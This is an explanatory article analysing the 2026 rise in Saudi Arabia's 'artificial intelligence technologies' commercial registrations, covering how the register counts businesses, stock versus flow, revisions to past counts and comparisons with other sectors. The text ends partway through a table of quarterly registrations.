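# The 31% rise in AI business registrations in Saudi Arabia, 2026

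## What did Saudi Arabia report in November 2026?

The number of active commercial registrations for "artificial intelligence technologies" in Saudi Arabia rose 31% in the year to the end of September 2026, from 18,846 to 24,693, according to the Ministry of Commerce, which keeps the country's business register. Saudi news outlets reported the figure several times that autumn. *Saudi Arabia’s AI business registrations surge 31% as digital economy expands* (Jambi, 2026) reported it in the English-language daily Arab News on 29 November.

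A business in Saudi Arabia needs a commercial registration to trade. The registration shows which activities the business may carry on, taken from an official list that includes "artificial intelligence technologies". A registration is active while it is in force, even if the business has no customers or staff. The ministry counts each registration as one, whether it belongs to a firm with two hundred engineers or to one person with no clients yet. So 24,693 is the number of permissions to do AI business. It is harder to tell from this figure how many firms build or sell AI, how many people they employ, or how much they earn.

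### The register

Businesses register mainly as establishments or companies. In the ministry's figures, an establishment is a business registered to one owner. A company is a legal person separate from its owners. *Saudi commercial registrations reach 1.9mln as AI, tourism sectors drive growth* (Zawya, July 2026) reports 1,918,512 active registrations, of which 1,280,505, or about two-thirds, were establishments and 638,007 were companies. Companies are growing much faster, however. Okaz, a Saudi daily, reported from the ministry's mid-2026 figures that the number of establishments had risen 18% in five years and the number of limited liability companies 173%. The 24,693 AI registrations make up about 1.3% of the register.

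The Saudi Ministry of Commerce publishes its counts every quarter in the Business Sector Bulletin. The bulletin includes a set of "promising sectors" that the government wants to grow under Vision 2030, the programme it began in 2016 to make the economy less dependent on oil. The ministry's press release for the third quarter of 2025, *Commerce Issues the Business Sector Bulletin* (2025), listed game development, augmented reality, logistics and e-commerce among these sectors.

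*Existing commercial registrations in Saudi Arabia surpass 1.8 mn in Q4-25* (Gad, 2026) describes the ministry as a key driver of Vision 2030's economic diversification. The ministry counts registrations and is also trying to make them easier to obtain and keep. This is no reason to doubt its arithmetic, but a rising count can reflect an easier procedure as well as more business.

### The four technology activities

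The November reports covered AI alongside three other technology activities. *AI activity registrations in Saudi Arabia grow 31% during 2026* (2026), published on 24 November in the Arabic-language business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, gave the counts for both years. The last row is the sum of those counts, and the "increase" column is the difference between the two years.

| Activity | Active registrations, end of Q3 2025 | Active registrations, end of Q3 2026 | Increase | Growth |
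|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI technologies | 18,846 | 24,693 | 5,847 | 31% |
| Cloud computing services | 5,466 | 7,362 | 1,896 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | 9,238 | 11,274 | 2,036 | 22% |
| Electronic games | 784 | 981 | 197 | 25% |
| Sum of the four | 34,334 | 44,310 | 9,976 | 29% |

The 31% rise is the increase of 5,847 registrations divided by the starting count of 18,846. Cloud computing grew by a larger percentage, but from a starting count less than a third the size. AI added more registrations than the other three activities combined.

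The caption to Jambi's article also gives a "combined" rise of 29% for the four activities. This comes from the sums in the last row (9,976 / 34,334 = 0.291); a plain average of the four growth rates would give 28%. AI makes up 56% of the combined total and 59% of the combined increase, so the 29% largely reflects growth in AI, slightly lowered by slower growth in cybersecurity.

Adding the rows can also count a registration more than once, because one that lists both AI and cloud computing appears in both rows. The 44,310 is therefore a count of listings. The number of separate registrations could be anywhere from 24,693, if every cloud, cybersecurity and games registration also lists AI, to 44,310, if none overlap. The overlap is probably substantial, since a small software business has good reason to list several related activities. The growth in separate registrations may also differ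 from 29%. It would be lower if more holders now list two or three of these activities than a year ago.

News reports translate the name of the activity in the games row differently. Arab News calls it "video game development", while Fast Company Middle East, which reported 841 registrations for it at the end of 2025, calls it "electronic games manufacturing". The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *474,000 active commercial registrations for establishments are owned by youth* (2025) lists 8,260 registrations under "electronic game development" in the middle of 2025, about ten times the Fast Company figure. The 981 registrations in the games row must therefore belong to a different and narrower item on the official list than the news labels suggest, and it would be a mistake to read them as the number of Saudi game studios.

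### Stock and flow

The 31% describes a stock, which is the number of registrations in force on a given date. A flow is the number issued or removed over a period. The easiest way to misread the November headline is to take the stock for a flow and conclude that Saudi Arabia issued 31% more AI registrations than it had the year before. Nothing in the figures supports that. One line of arithmetic connects the two:

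stock at the end = stock at the start + registrations that entered − registrations that left

The number of AI registrations grew by 5,847 over the twelve months, after subtracting those that left from those that entered. That increase could come from 6,500 new registrations and 653 exits, or from 10,000 and 4,153, so it does not show whether new registrations rose from the previous year. If there had been 8,000 new registrations the year before (an invented number), 6,500 this year would be a fall of 19%, even with the same 31% rise in the total.

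Something like this happened in the register as a whole. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce said it issued more than 128,000 registrations of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025, when the total stood at more than 1.7 million. In the second quarter of 2026 it issued just over 71,000, according to Okaz, and the total had passed 1.91 million. Quarterly registrations were down by more than 40%, though some of the drop may be seasonal because the quarters fall at different times of year. The total still rose because more registrations were added than removed.

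At least 12,000 registrations must have left the register in the first half of 2026. Gad put the total number of registrations above 1.86 million at the end of 2025, so Zawya's total for the middle of 2026 was at most about 58,500 higher, but the ministry issued over 71,000 in the second quarter alone. Probably many more than 12,000 left, since there were new registrations in the first quarter too.

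The press has confused registrations issued with registrations in force before. Arab News' *Saudi tech sector surges with spike in AI and Cloud service registrations* (2024) reports that the kingdom issued 8,948 AI registrations in the second quarter of 2024. At that pace, the ministry would have issued nearly 45,000 more over the next five quarters, yet only 18,846 were in force at the end of that period. The 8,948 was almost certainly the total in force. The mistake is easy to make because the ministry releases both figures together. Sharikat Mubasher's *Saudi commerce ministry grants over 128k registers in Q3-25* distinguishes them by calling registrations in force "existing", and Arabic reports use an equivalent word.

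The 31% rise in AI registrations was measured from the end of September 2025 to the end of September 2026. Al-Eqtisadiah's headline describes it as growth "during 2026", but a quarter of that period fell in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, registrations rose by 2,102, or 9%, from 22,591 to 24,693. The end-of-June figure comes from *AI registrations rise 33% and cloud computing 42%*, published by the Saudi news site Akhbaar 24.

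### From September to November

The 31% annual rise that made headlines in November had already been reported on 22 September, when Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI commercial registrations jump 31% amid Year of AI push* (2026) gave a slightly earlier count of 24,552. The article tied the rise to the government's designation of 2026 as the Year of Artificial Intelligence. It also ranked AI as the fastest-growing Vision 2030 sector, but cloud computing is ahead in the end-of-quarter figures.

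The September count is 141 lower than the final count. The total grew by about 23 registrations a day over the third quarter, so 141 is roughly six days' growth. The article came out eight days before the quarter ended, so the two numbers are consistent with a single running count read about a week apart.

Figures for the end of the third quarter were out by 14 October. Akhbaar 24's *E-commerce registrations grow 25% by the end of the third quarter* led with e-commerce but also reported rises of 31% in AI registrations and 35% in cloud computing. Al-Yaum's *25% growth in e-commerce registrations in Saudi Arabia at the end of the third quarter* (2026) gave the same e-commerce total, 52,259, that morning. The ministry had announced its third-quarter bulletin on 14 October the year before, so these figures probably came from the 2026 edition.

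Al-Eqtisadiah published the most careful of the reports, *1.9 million commercial registrations in Saudi Arabia, and promising sectors expand* (2026), on 4 November. It rounds the AI count to 24,700 and cautions that more registrations do not necessarily bring a matching rise in revenue or value added, a point missing from the newspaper's later article on the four activities. The report treats registrations as an early indicator, with the actual results to appear later in data on investment, production and employment.

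The ministry then released the same quarter's data by sector. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Commercial registrations for manufacturing in Saudi Arabia rise 18%* (2026) covered manufacturing and mining on Tuesday 10 November, and its *Saudi commercial registrations for logistics services grow 35%* (2026) covered logistics on Tuesday 17 November. The technology figures followed on Tuesday 24 November, which fits the weekly pattern. By then the AI growth rate had been public for almost six weeks.

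The ministry's logistics instalment allows a small check on the year-earlier counts used to calculate growth. It gives 22,097 logistics registrations for the third quarter of 2025, while Sharikat Mubasher reported 22,290 at the time. The ministry may have revised the figure or taken the two counts on different days. The gap is under 1%, and an error of that size in the AI baseline would move the growth rate by only about one percentage point, to 30% or 32%.

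The page summary of Akhbaar 24's *AI registrations grow 31% during 2026*, dated 24 November, contains a larger error: it gives the AI total as 246,000 instead of 24,693. Someone, or some software, seems to have shortened 24,693 to 24.6 thousand and then dropped the decimal point. The mistake is easy to spot because 246,000 would be about 13% of all registrations in the country, and nearly as many as manufacturing has.

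All these reports draw on one count by one ministry, and Al-Eqtisadiah and Akhbaar 24 share a publisher, the Saudi Research and Media Group. Their matching figures suggest that the outlets, with one exception, copied the number correctly, but provide no evidence about the businesses behind it. Repetition can also make the growth look larger than it was. A reader who saw AI registrations "jump 31%" in Arab News in September and "surge 31%" there in November could reasonably have mistaken one rise for two.

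## What does a business need to do to be counted as an AI business?

Saudi Arabia counts a business as an AI business if it lists "artificial intelligence technologies" as an activity on its commercial registration. The rules require the business to prove within 90 days that it is practising the activity, but it is unclear what proof the registrar accepts or how often anyone checks.

These rules belong to a new Commercial Register Law and its regulations, which took effect on 3 April 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *New Laws of Commercial Registration and Trade Names take effect on Thursday*, 2025). They were in force for the whole year in which AI registrations rose 31%.

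### Applying for a registration

The *Commercial Register Law* (2024), in the official English translation from the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, requires every merchant, whether a person or a company, to register. The first step is to reserve a trade name. According to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia’s recently issued Regulations of the Commercial Registration Law* (2025), the name can be in Arabic or English, and the registrar rejects names that are too close to an existing one, such as those that differ by one letter. The registrar has 10 days to decide, or up to 30 if other agencies must approve the name. An approved name stays reserved for 60 days.

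The merchant then applies online, giving a name, address and ID number, the trade name, the legal form of the business, its capital, its managers and its main place of business. The regulations require further details. In the draft that the Saudi news site Amlak described, these included the type of activity the merchant "wishes" to practise, so the entry at first records what the merchant intends to do. The registrar must decide on a complete application within 10 days.

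The law's list of required data does not include information about employees, customers or sales, and the law does not hold the registrar responsible for the accuracy of what merchants submit. Okaz reported that, under the regulations, false data that misleads others can bring a fine of 10,000 riyals (about $2,700). But an owner who lists AI as an activity because they hope to do AI work has not obviously said anything false.

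Registration fees are harder to establish. The law leaves them to the regulations, and Okaz's detailed account of the regulations covers fines but not fees. *Annual Confirmation of Commercial Registration*, a page by AstroLabs, which sells company set-up services, quotes 6,000 riyals for an initial registration and 1,200 riyals a year after that. A vendor's quote is weak evidence, and a one-person establishment may well pay less than a company.

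Some small businesses can trade without registering. Okaz lists licensed seasonal traders, street vendors, home-based family producers and very small firms that operate through licensed business incubators. A two-person AI start-up in an incubator might therefore be selling software without appearing in the count.

### The AI code

Merchants choose their activities from a national classification. Saudi Arabia adopted it for its government bodies on 1 January 2018, according to the General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT, 2017). It is based on the fourth version of the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), which statistics offices around the world use to sort businesses by what they do. The first four digits of a Saudi code identify the UN class, and the last two identify a narrower activity within it.

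AI technologies have the code 620113 in the *MISA Activity List*, the consultancy Batic Firm's copy of the activity list used by the Ministry of Investment. The code falls under computer programming (class 6201). The UN classification has no class for AI, so Saudi Arabia added the category.

Batic Firm's list names the AI activity but doesn't describe it. The official descriptions of neighbouring codes, in GASTAT's *The National Classification for the Economic Activities (ISIC4)* (2021), are very broad. Robotics includes assembling hardware, programming applications, "business development" and technical services. The description of virtual reality ends with "all tasks related to" the technology. If the AI description follows the same pattern, the code would cover both a laboratory that trains its own models and a reseller that installs another company's chatbot.

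The list also has separate codes for robotics, autonomous vehicles, application development, and big data and data science. A company that writes software for self-driving cars could reasonably register under autonomous vehicles alone, and would then not be included in the AI count. The count can therefore leave out some businesses that do a lot of AI work, and because the AI code's description is broad, it can also include businesses that do little.

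### Licences and proof of activity

Some activities need a licence from a sector regulator as well as a commercial registration. The Commercial Register Law does not name AI as one of them. The communications regulator, CST, offers IT and emerging-technology businesses a free registration that takes five working days (*Technology Enterprise Registration Service*). It is unclear whether an AI business needs this registration before it can trade.

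If an activity needs no licence, the merchant must provide proof of practising it within 90 days of registration, according to Okaz. Otherwise the registrar must strike off the entry, though the registrar may extend the deadline with or without a request from the merchant. If the activity needs a licence, the merchant must obtain one within the same 90 days.

If the registrar enforced this strictly, the AI count would be much better evidence of an AI industry, because every AI registration more than three months old would belong to a business that had shown at least some sign of AI work. But Okaz's account does not specify what counts as proof. A signed contract for an AI system would be convincing, while an office lease or a website would show very little. The power to extend the deadline weakens the test further.

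Even strict enforcement would leave the newest entries unchecked. AI registrations rose by 2,102 in the third quarter of 2026, so at least about that many, or about one in twelve of the total, had been on the register for roughly 90 days or less when the ministry took its count.

### Foreign investors

Okaz reports that a foreign investor applying for a commercial registration must submit proof of registration with the Ministry of Investment or another competent authority, along with any other documents the registrar asks for and certified Arabic translations. Batic Firm lists AI technologies under a "services investment licence", which also covers hotels and software publishing.

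The Saudi Ministry of Investment's *Investor Guide* (2026) sets out requirements by type of activity, including minimum capital and the share that Saudi nationals must hold. Foreign firms therefore face a check that Saudi-owned businesses avoid. Okaz reports that a foreign company must also have at least 30 days left on its investment licence to complete its yearly confirmation. An AI registration held by a foreign company is probably a somewhat stronger sign of a real business than one held by a local sole owner, because it takes more effort to get and keep.

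### One registration per business

The old law required a business to have a main registration plus a subsidiary one for each branch. Under the new law, one registration can cover all of a merchant's branches and activities across the country. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *Most important differences between the previous and new laws* (2024) also notes that a registration no longer has to be tied to a city. Each business now has a single identifying number that begins with 7, as the Saudi central bank (SAMA) told commercial banks in *Emphasizing on the Implementation of the Provisions of the Commercial Register Law* (2025).

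Some subsidiary registrations remain because owners have five years, until April 2030, to deal with them. By October 2025 owners had cancelled about 39,000, or 8.7% of all subsidiary registrations, according to Saudi Gazette's *39,000 sub-commercial registrations, costing SR21 million, cancelled since April* (2025). This implies there were originally about 450,000. If the ministry's total of 1.7 million active registrations at that time included them, they made up roughly a quarter of the register.

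Saudi Gazette describes three ways to deal with a subsidiary registration. The owner of an establishment can transfer the registration to someone else, who then holds it as a main registration. An establishment or a company can also transfer it to a new company. Neither transfer should change the number of registrations. The third way is to cancel the subsidiary registration and move its activities to the main one, which reduces the total by one even though no business has closed.

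A merger of this kind lowers the AI count only if both registrations listed AI as an activity. If only the subsidiary registration did, the AI entry moves to the main registration, so the AI count stays the same while the whole register shrinks by one. The reform can therefore make AI appear to grow faster than the rest of the register without any change in what businesses do.

The single registration also makes long lists of activities more natural. Article 9 of the law allows a merchant to register several activities "even if such activities are not related to each other". For example, the table of amendments in *The articles of the articles of association to be amended/added* (2026), from the listed Saudi company Saleh Abdulaziz Al Rashed & Sons Co., includes AI technologies among many other activities, next to robotics, 3D printing and military software. All four have codes in class 6201,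 which suggests that the drafter went through the class and took several codes together. The company may have plans for each activity, but a list like this is also an easy way to leave room for future business.

### Staying active

Registrations used to have an expiry date. Now they stay in force as long as the merchant confirms the data once a year, counting from the original date of registration. The law sets out what happens if the merchant does not:

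1. The merchant has 90 days after the due date to confirm, and the registrar must give 14 days' notice before suspending the registration.
2. The suspension lasts for a year. During that time the merchant can end it by confirming the data and paying the fees and a fine, which Okaz puts at 500 riyals for an establishment and 1,200 for a limited liability company.
3. After the year, the registrar strikes off an establishment. A company or a foreign branch instead loses the right to have the suspension lifted, and the ministry may ask the owners or a court to dissolve it.

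A suspended registration probably drops out of the active count at the first step. SAMA told banks to treat suspended registrations like expired ones, and Okaz lists an "active" registration among the conditions for the yearly confirmation, which suggests that "active" is a status in the register's database. If so, a late confirmation can also raise the count, because a suspended business that pays its fine becomes active again.

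Abandoned registrations can stay in the count for more than a year. Suppose someone registers an AI establishment on 1 October 2025 and gives up a week later without telling the ministry. The first confirmation is due on 1 October 2026, and the 90 days run until 30 December. The registration would still have been active at the end of September 2026, unless the registrar had removed it for lack of proof that the owner was practising the activity.

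No business that registered after early July 2025 could have been suspended by the end of September 2026 for missing a yearly confirmation. That includes every business that first registered during the year of the 31% rise. The yearly confirmation may still remove many idle AI registrations eventually.

According to the ministry, the registrar under the old law gave notice to merchants who had stopped trading and struck them off 30 days later, whereas it now strikes them off a year after suspension. Whether the longer wait raises the active count depends on how quickly the registrar used to find out that a business had stopped trading, and on whether the count includes suspended registrations.

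Far more registrations left the register in the first half of 2026 than the minimum of 12,000 implied by the ministry's figures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Business Sector Surges with 46,900 New Companies* (2026) reports that the government's business registration centre set up 46,900 companies and registered 86,800 establishments in those six months. If these figures cover the same kinds of registration as the ministry's total, at least 75,000 left, more than half as many as entered. Some of these were probably subsidiary registrations that owners had merged into main ones, so the figure is not a count of failed businesses.

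### An IT shop adds AI

In an invented example, a shop in Riyadh has sold and repaired laptops since 2021. In June 2026, its owner decides to offer AI tools to local businesses and adds "artificial intelligence technologies" to the shop's registration.

The owner can keep the same registration and trade name, but has to update the register within 15 days of a change to the recorded data. The fee for the update is unclear, but the shop doesn't pay for a second registration. If the activity needs no licence, the owner then has 90 days to show that the shop is carrying it out. The shop's next yearly confirmation is still due on the anniversary of its 2021 registration.

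According to Okaz, the regulations require the registrar to strike off "the entry" if the owner provides no proof. This could mean the AI activity or the shop's whole registration. Removing only the activity seems more sensible if the shop still sells laptops.

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce does not explain in its bulletin announcements how it counts AI businesses. *Ministry of Commerce Issues Q2 2025 Business Sector Bulletin* (2025) refers to registrations "related to" AI technologies, and the ministry's notice for the following quarter refers to registrations "in activities such as" those it lists. The two main possibilities are that the ministry counts every active registration that lists AI, or only those for which AI is the main activity.

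| Event | Change in AI count if every listing counts | Change if only the main activity counts |
|---|---|---|
| A new firm registers with AI as its main activity | +1 | +1 |
| The laptop shop adds AI as a sideline | +1 | 0 |
| A new marketing agency includes AI in a list of ten activities | +1 | 0 |
| A retailer absorbs its subsidiary registration, whose main activity is AI | 0, or −1 if the retailer already listed AI | −1 |

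The first reading is more likely. The law puts no limit on unrelated activities and does not require applicants to state a main activity. The simplest way to count registrations by activity is to search for every one with the code. The best argument for the second reading is that GASTAT designed the national classification to place each business under its main activity. But that rule is for compiling economic statistics, and the ministry need not follow it when counting entries in its own register.

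Alternatively, "related to" could cover a group of codes, with robotics or data science counted as AI. This seems less likely, since the same notice lists big data and data analytics separately.

The ministry could settle whether one registration can count under several activities by publishing the count for every activity. If those counts added up to more than the 1.9 million total registrations, some registrations would have to be counted more than once. Without those figures, the most likely reading is that the laptop shop is included in the AI count, so the count can rise without any new business opening.

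## How has the number changed since 2021?

The number of active AI registrations in Saudi Arabia has more than quadrupled since 2021, from 5,762 to 24,693. It grew by over 40% a year in 2023 and 2024. The 31% rise in the year to September 2026 was slower, but it added more registrations than any earlier year in the series. The ministry has revised its past AI counts several times, always upward, so the growth rates are less certain than they look.

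The counts for 2021 and 2022 are retrospective, since *MC releases first quarterly bulletin covering business sector for Q1 2023* (Saudi Ministry of Commerce, 2023) announced the first Business Sector Bulletin. They come from a yearly series in the bulletin for the first quarter of 2026. Saudi Gazette (2026) reports the series with the middle three years rounded to the nearest hundred. *Saudi commercial registrations reach 1.89m as 71k new businesses launch in Q1* (Arab News, 2026) gives the exact count for the end of 2025. The June 2026 count is from *E-commerce, logistics registers in Saudi Arabia rise by over 20% in Q2-26* (Gad, 2026), and the September count is from Al-Eqtisadiah.

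| Date | Active AI registrations | Added since the row above | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,762 | | |
| 2022 | about 7,200 | about 1,400 | 25% |
| 2023 | about 10,300 | about 3,100 | 43% |
| 2024 | about 14,600 | about 4,300 | 42% |
| End of 2025 | 19,638 | about 5,000 | 35% |
| End of June 2026 | 22,591 | 2,953 (six months) | 33% |
| End of September 2026 | 24,693 | 2,102 (three months) | 31% |

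Because of the rounding, growth could have been from 41% to 45% in 2023 and from 41% to 43% in 2024, so it is unclear which year was faster. The compound rate from 2021 to 2025, or the steady yearly rate that would give the same total growth, was (19,638 / 5,762)^(1/4) − 1, about 36%.

The new register law, which took effect in April 2025, could have raised the count by keeping idle registrations active for longer. But growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024, so any such effect was too small to stand out.

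### Slower growth, larger additions

Percentage growth fell even though more registrations were added, because the starting count was much larger. In 2023, the count began at 7,200 and grew 43% with about 3,100 additional registrations. In the year to September 2026, it rose by 5,847, nearly twice the 2023 increase, but 43% growth would have required about 8,100.

The number of registrations grew by 5,055, or 26%, in the first nine months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. A full year at the same pace would give 36% growth, no slower than the average since 2021. The 31% figure is lower than this full-year rate because it also covers the last three months of 2025, when the number rose by only 792.

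Growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 looks oddly slow. The count rose by about 1,860 in the previous quarter and by nearly 1,500 a quarter in the first half of 2026. The ministry's revisions to past counts may explain this, since the September 2025 figure comes from a later publication than the December one. The twelve-month increase of 5,847 is safer to use than the nine-month figure because the ministry published its starting and ending counts together.

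### Was it a surge?

Jambi used the word "surge" in the headline of the November article. The number of registrations is certainly growing fast: at 31% a year, it would double in a little over two and a half years. But "surge" also suggests a sudden increase, and the growth rates that the ministry published with each count have been falling:

- 53% in the year to June 2024
- 34% in the year to June 2025
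- 34% in the year to December 2025
- 33% in the year to June 2026
- 31% in the year to September 2026

Arab News also used "surges" for the 53% rise in 2024, when the word fitted better.

Growth in AI business registrations since mid-2025 is better described as steady, at about a third a year, than as a surge. The strongest evidence for a surge in 2026 is the third quarter, when the count rose by 9%, an annual rate of 43%. However, it also rose by roughly 11% in the third quarter of 2025, so summer may be a busy time for AI registrations.

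### The 240% claim

In April 2026, the ministry announced that AI registrations had grown 240% in "the past five years", Okaz reported. Registrations rose from 5,762 in 2021 to 19,638 in 2025, an increase of just over 240%. The data covers five calendar years, but only four years of growth separate the first count from the last.

The Saudi Ministry of Commerce usually measures five-year growth differently. Its bulletin for the third quarter of 2025 compared the number of companies with the number in 2020, and so did its fourth-quarter bulletin, according to Amlak's *123 thousand business records issued during the fourth quarter of 2025*.

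The 31% rise is a slowdown if the earlier 240% rise took four years, which is equivalent to 36% a year. If it took five years, the annual rate was only 28%, and 31% would look like an acceleration.

Some news outlets also misapplied the 240% figure. The headline of Ismail (2026), *Saudi AI Sector sees 240% growth in commercial registrations in Q1-2026*, puts all the growth in one quarter, though the article gives the correct yearly figures. Saudi Gazette first reports the figure correctly, but later in the same article applies it to all commercial registrations. That would mean the whole register had only about 560,000 entries five years earlier, when establishments alone numbered more than a million.

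### Changes to past counts

The ministry has published two AI counts for the end of 2025. It gave 19,042 in January 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Vision 2030 sectors fuel company growth as 192k firms register* (2026), and 19,638 in the April bulletin. Later in April, it used 19,042 again when it described the 2025 Vision 2030 report, and gave 14,163 for 2024 instead of about 14,600 (Okaz). The Vision 2030 report may have used data from January.

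Sources differ much more on the mid-year counts. Gulf Industry, citing the state news agency, put AI registrations at 8,948 in the second quarter of 2024, while Argaam's *Commercial registers for AI technologies up 34% in Q2* (2025) gave 10,700 for the same quarter. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce counted 14,409 at the end of June 2025, but Gad's report of a 33% rise to 22,591 by June 2026 implies about 17,000 a year earlier.

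| Date of the count | First figure | Later figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 8,948 (July 2024) | about 10,700 (July 2025) | +20% |
| June 2025 | 14,409 (July 2025) | about 17,000 (July 2026) | +18% |
| December 2025 | 19,042 (January 2026) | 19,638 (April 2026) | +3% |

Neither Argaam nor Gad mentions a revision, so anyone who builds a series from old news reports will get misleading results. For example, Arab News reported 5,820 AI registrations for the second quarter of 2023, well below the 7,200 that the ministry now gives for 2022. Combining them would show a fall that probably never happened.

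One possible explanation is that the ministry works out past counts from the current register, using the date when each business first registered. The laptop shop in the earlier example registered in 2021 but did not add AI until June 2026, so it was not an AI registration in June 2025. This method would still include it in the June 2025 count, because the shop now lists AI and already existed then. Past counts would therefore rise whenever an older business added AI.

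This fits the AI figures quite well. The counts rose by 18% to 20% after a year and by 3% after three months, as they would if older businesses kept adding AI. Cloud computing seems to follow the same pattern. Its count more than doubled in 15 months, from 2,358 in June 2024 to 5,466 in September 2025, while the ministry was reporting cloud growth of around 40% a year.

The ministry can't be recounting every activity this way, because the e-commerce count didn't change. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s e-commerce sector sees 9.4% growth in Q3* (2024) put it at 39,769 for September 2024, and a year later Sharikat Mubasher gave the same figure for that month. The ministry may instead have widened the group of activities it counts as AI, but it would have had to do this more than once to produce all three differences in the table.

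If the first explanation is right, the 2021 count is also too high, because it includes businesses that existed then but added AI later. The real growth since 2021 would be more than 240%.

Other activities have inconsistencies too. The logistics count for September 2025 also changed, but only slightly and in the opposite direction, from 22,290 to 22,097. The count for June 2025 is a bigger problem. Gad reported 29,856 logistics registrations in June 2026, up 25%, which implies about 23,900 a year earlier. Logistics would then have lost around 1,800 registrations between June and September 2025.

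Arab News' *Saudi logistics business registrations jump 35% as trade activity expands* (2026) reported 35% growth for September 2026. A 35% rise from the year-earlier count of 22,097 gives about 29,800 registrations, almost the same as in June. Growth in logistics went from 25% to 35% in three months almost entirely because the September figure was compared with a lower year-earlier count.

The tourism figures are also inconsistent. In January 2026 the ministry reported that registrations for organising trips had risen 31% to 10,665, which implies about 8,100 in 2024. Okaz's April report gives the same total for 2025 but only 6,476 for 2024, which would make the rise 65%. It also gives 814 registrations for electronic games, while the January release gave 841, probably because someone swapped two digits.

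### How far could the 31% move?

A revision's effect on the 31% depends on whether it changes one of the two counts or both. A change as small as the one in logistics would move the growth rate by only about a percentage point, but the two AI counts for the end of 2025 differ by 3.1%. An error of that size in the September 2025 count would mean the true growth rate was 27% if the count was too low, or 35% if it was too high.

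The April bulletin raised the counts for both 2024 and 2025 by about 3%, so the growth rate for 2025 barely changed. It was 34% on the January figures and 35% on the April ones.

The mid-year revisions could affect the growth rate much more. The ministry reported 33% growth in the year to June 2026, but growth was 57% when measured against the 14,409 it had published a year earlier. The AI count it originally published for September 2025 is unclear. If that count was below 18,846 by the same proportion as in June, it would have been about 16,000, and growth since then would be 54%.

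The better estimate depends on how the ministry counts AI registrations. If the ministry has widened its definition of AI, 54% is too high because it comes from comparing a narrow count with a broad one, and 31% is more accurate. If it dates AI registrations by when the business first registered, 31% is too low because it leaves out older businesses that added AI during the year, which would already be in the 2025 count.

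The counts that the ministry published at the time also show growth in AI registrations slowing, from 61% in the year to June 2025 to 57% in the year to June 2026. The number of registrations added each year still rose, from 5,461 to 8,182.

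## Is AI growing faster than the rest of the register?

AI registrations rose 31% in the year to September 2026, while the Saudi register as a whole grew by roughly 8%. Every other activity for which the Ministry of Commerce released figures that autumn also outgrew the register, with road freight and tourist lodges growing by 52%. A likely reason is that businesses are listing more activities on each registration, so the count for an activity rises faster than the number of businesses.

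### AI against other activities

The transport figures in the table are ministry data that Al-Eqtisadiah published on 17 November 2026; it published the manufacturing and mining figures a week earlier. Most of the tourism and exhibition figures come from Al-Eqtisadiah's overview of 4 November, which gives rounded totals and growth rates, so the year-earlier counts in those rows are estimates. The lodge count is from TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia records 52pc growth in tourist lodge registrations in Q3 2026* (2026), and the e-commerce counts are from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi E-commerce Registrations Rise 25% in Q3 2026* (2026).

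| Activity | End of Q3 2025 | End of Q3 2026 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road freight | 68,697 | 104,612 | 35,915 | 52% |
| Tourist lodges | about 11,900 | 18,115 | about 6,200 | 52% |
| Storage in ports and free zones | 6,228 | 9,111 | 2,883 | 46% |
| Car engines and parts | 832 | 1,207 | 375 | 45% |
| Logistics services | 22,097 | 29,992 | 7,895 | 36% |
| Solar panels and parts | 1,270 | 1,700 | 430 | 34% |
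| Organising tours | about 9,100 | about 12,000 | about 2,900 | 32% |
| All transport and storage | 141,180 | 185,554 | 44,374 | 31% |
| **AI technologies** | **18,846** | **24,693** | **5,847** | **31%** |
| Managing tourist accommodation | about 16,000 | about 20,600 | about 4,600 | 29% |
| E-commerce | 41,682 | 52,259 | 10,577 | 25% |
| All manufacturing | 215,697 | 255,188 | 39,491 | 18% |
| Conferences and exhibitions | about 28,300 | about 32,500 | about 4,200 | 15% |
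| Mining and quarrying | 11,263 | 12,831 | 1,568 | 14% |

The ministry's growth rates for logistics, solar panels and mining are one percentage point lower, at 35%, 33% and 13%, apparently because it dropped the decimals. The logistics rate also depends on a count from a year earlier that looks too low compared with the ministry's other figures.

AI was the eleventh fastest-growing of 18 activities when cloud computing, cybersecurity, electronic games and tour guides (up 33%) are included. Transport and storage as a whole, with more than seven times as many registrations, grew slightly faster than AI. Road freight alone added six times as many registrations as AI did.

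AI ranked higher a year earlier. *Saudi Vision 2030 sectors fuel company growth* (Arab News, 2026), which covers the ministry's figures for 2025, lists eight activities, led by AI with growth of 34%, ahead of tour organising at 31% and virtual and augmented reality at 29%. AI growth has since fallen by only three percentage points. AI ranks lower in autumn 2026 mostly because the list is longer and now includes freight, lodges and car parts.

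### How fast did the whole register grow?

There is no exact total of active registrations for the start or end of the year in which AI registrations grew 31%. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce announced more than 1.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, and Al-Eqtisadiah put the total at about 1.9 million in November 2026. Growth between those rounded figures would be about 12%, but better estimates are possible.

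Gad reports that the register passed 1.86 million at the end of 2025, up 4.2% from the previous quarter, which implies a starting total of about 1,785,000 for September 2025.

The closest exact figure for the final total is the 1,918,512 that Zawya reported for mid-2026. The register grew by about 58,500 in the first half of the year, or about 29,000 a quarter. One more quarter at that pace would bring it to about 1,948,000 in September.

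These estimates imply that the register grew by 9%. If it did not grow after June, the figure would be 7.5%, so about 8% is a reasonable middle estimate. Even a September total of just under 2 million would mean growth of 12%, well below AI's 31%.

AI's share of the register therefore rose from about 1.1% to 1.3%. The register gained between 125,000 and 165,000 registrations over the year, and the increase in AI registrations equaled about 4% of that.

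The gap between AI's growth rate and the whole register's has probably widened, mainly because the register's growth slowed. The register had more than 1.5 million active registrations in the third quarter of 2024, according to Arab News. If the figure was below 1.6 million, the register grew by at least 11% over the following year. AI registrations grew by about a third in both years.

### New registrations and removals

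According to Arab News, the ministry issued 154,638 registrations in the first quarter of 2025 and 71,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a fall of 54%.

| Quarter | Registrations issued | Active at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 154,638 | |
| Q2 2025 | over 80,000 | over 1.7 million |
| Q3 2025 | over 128,000 | about 1,785,000 (estimate) |
| Q4 2025 | 123,000 | over 1.86 million |
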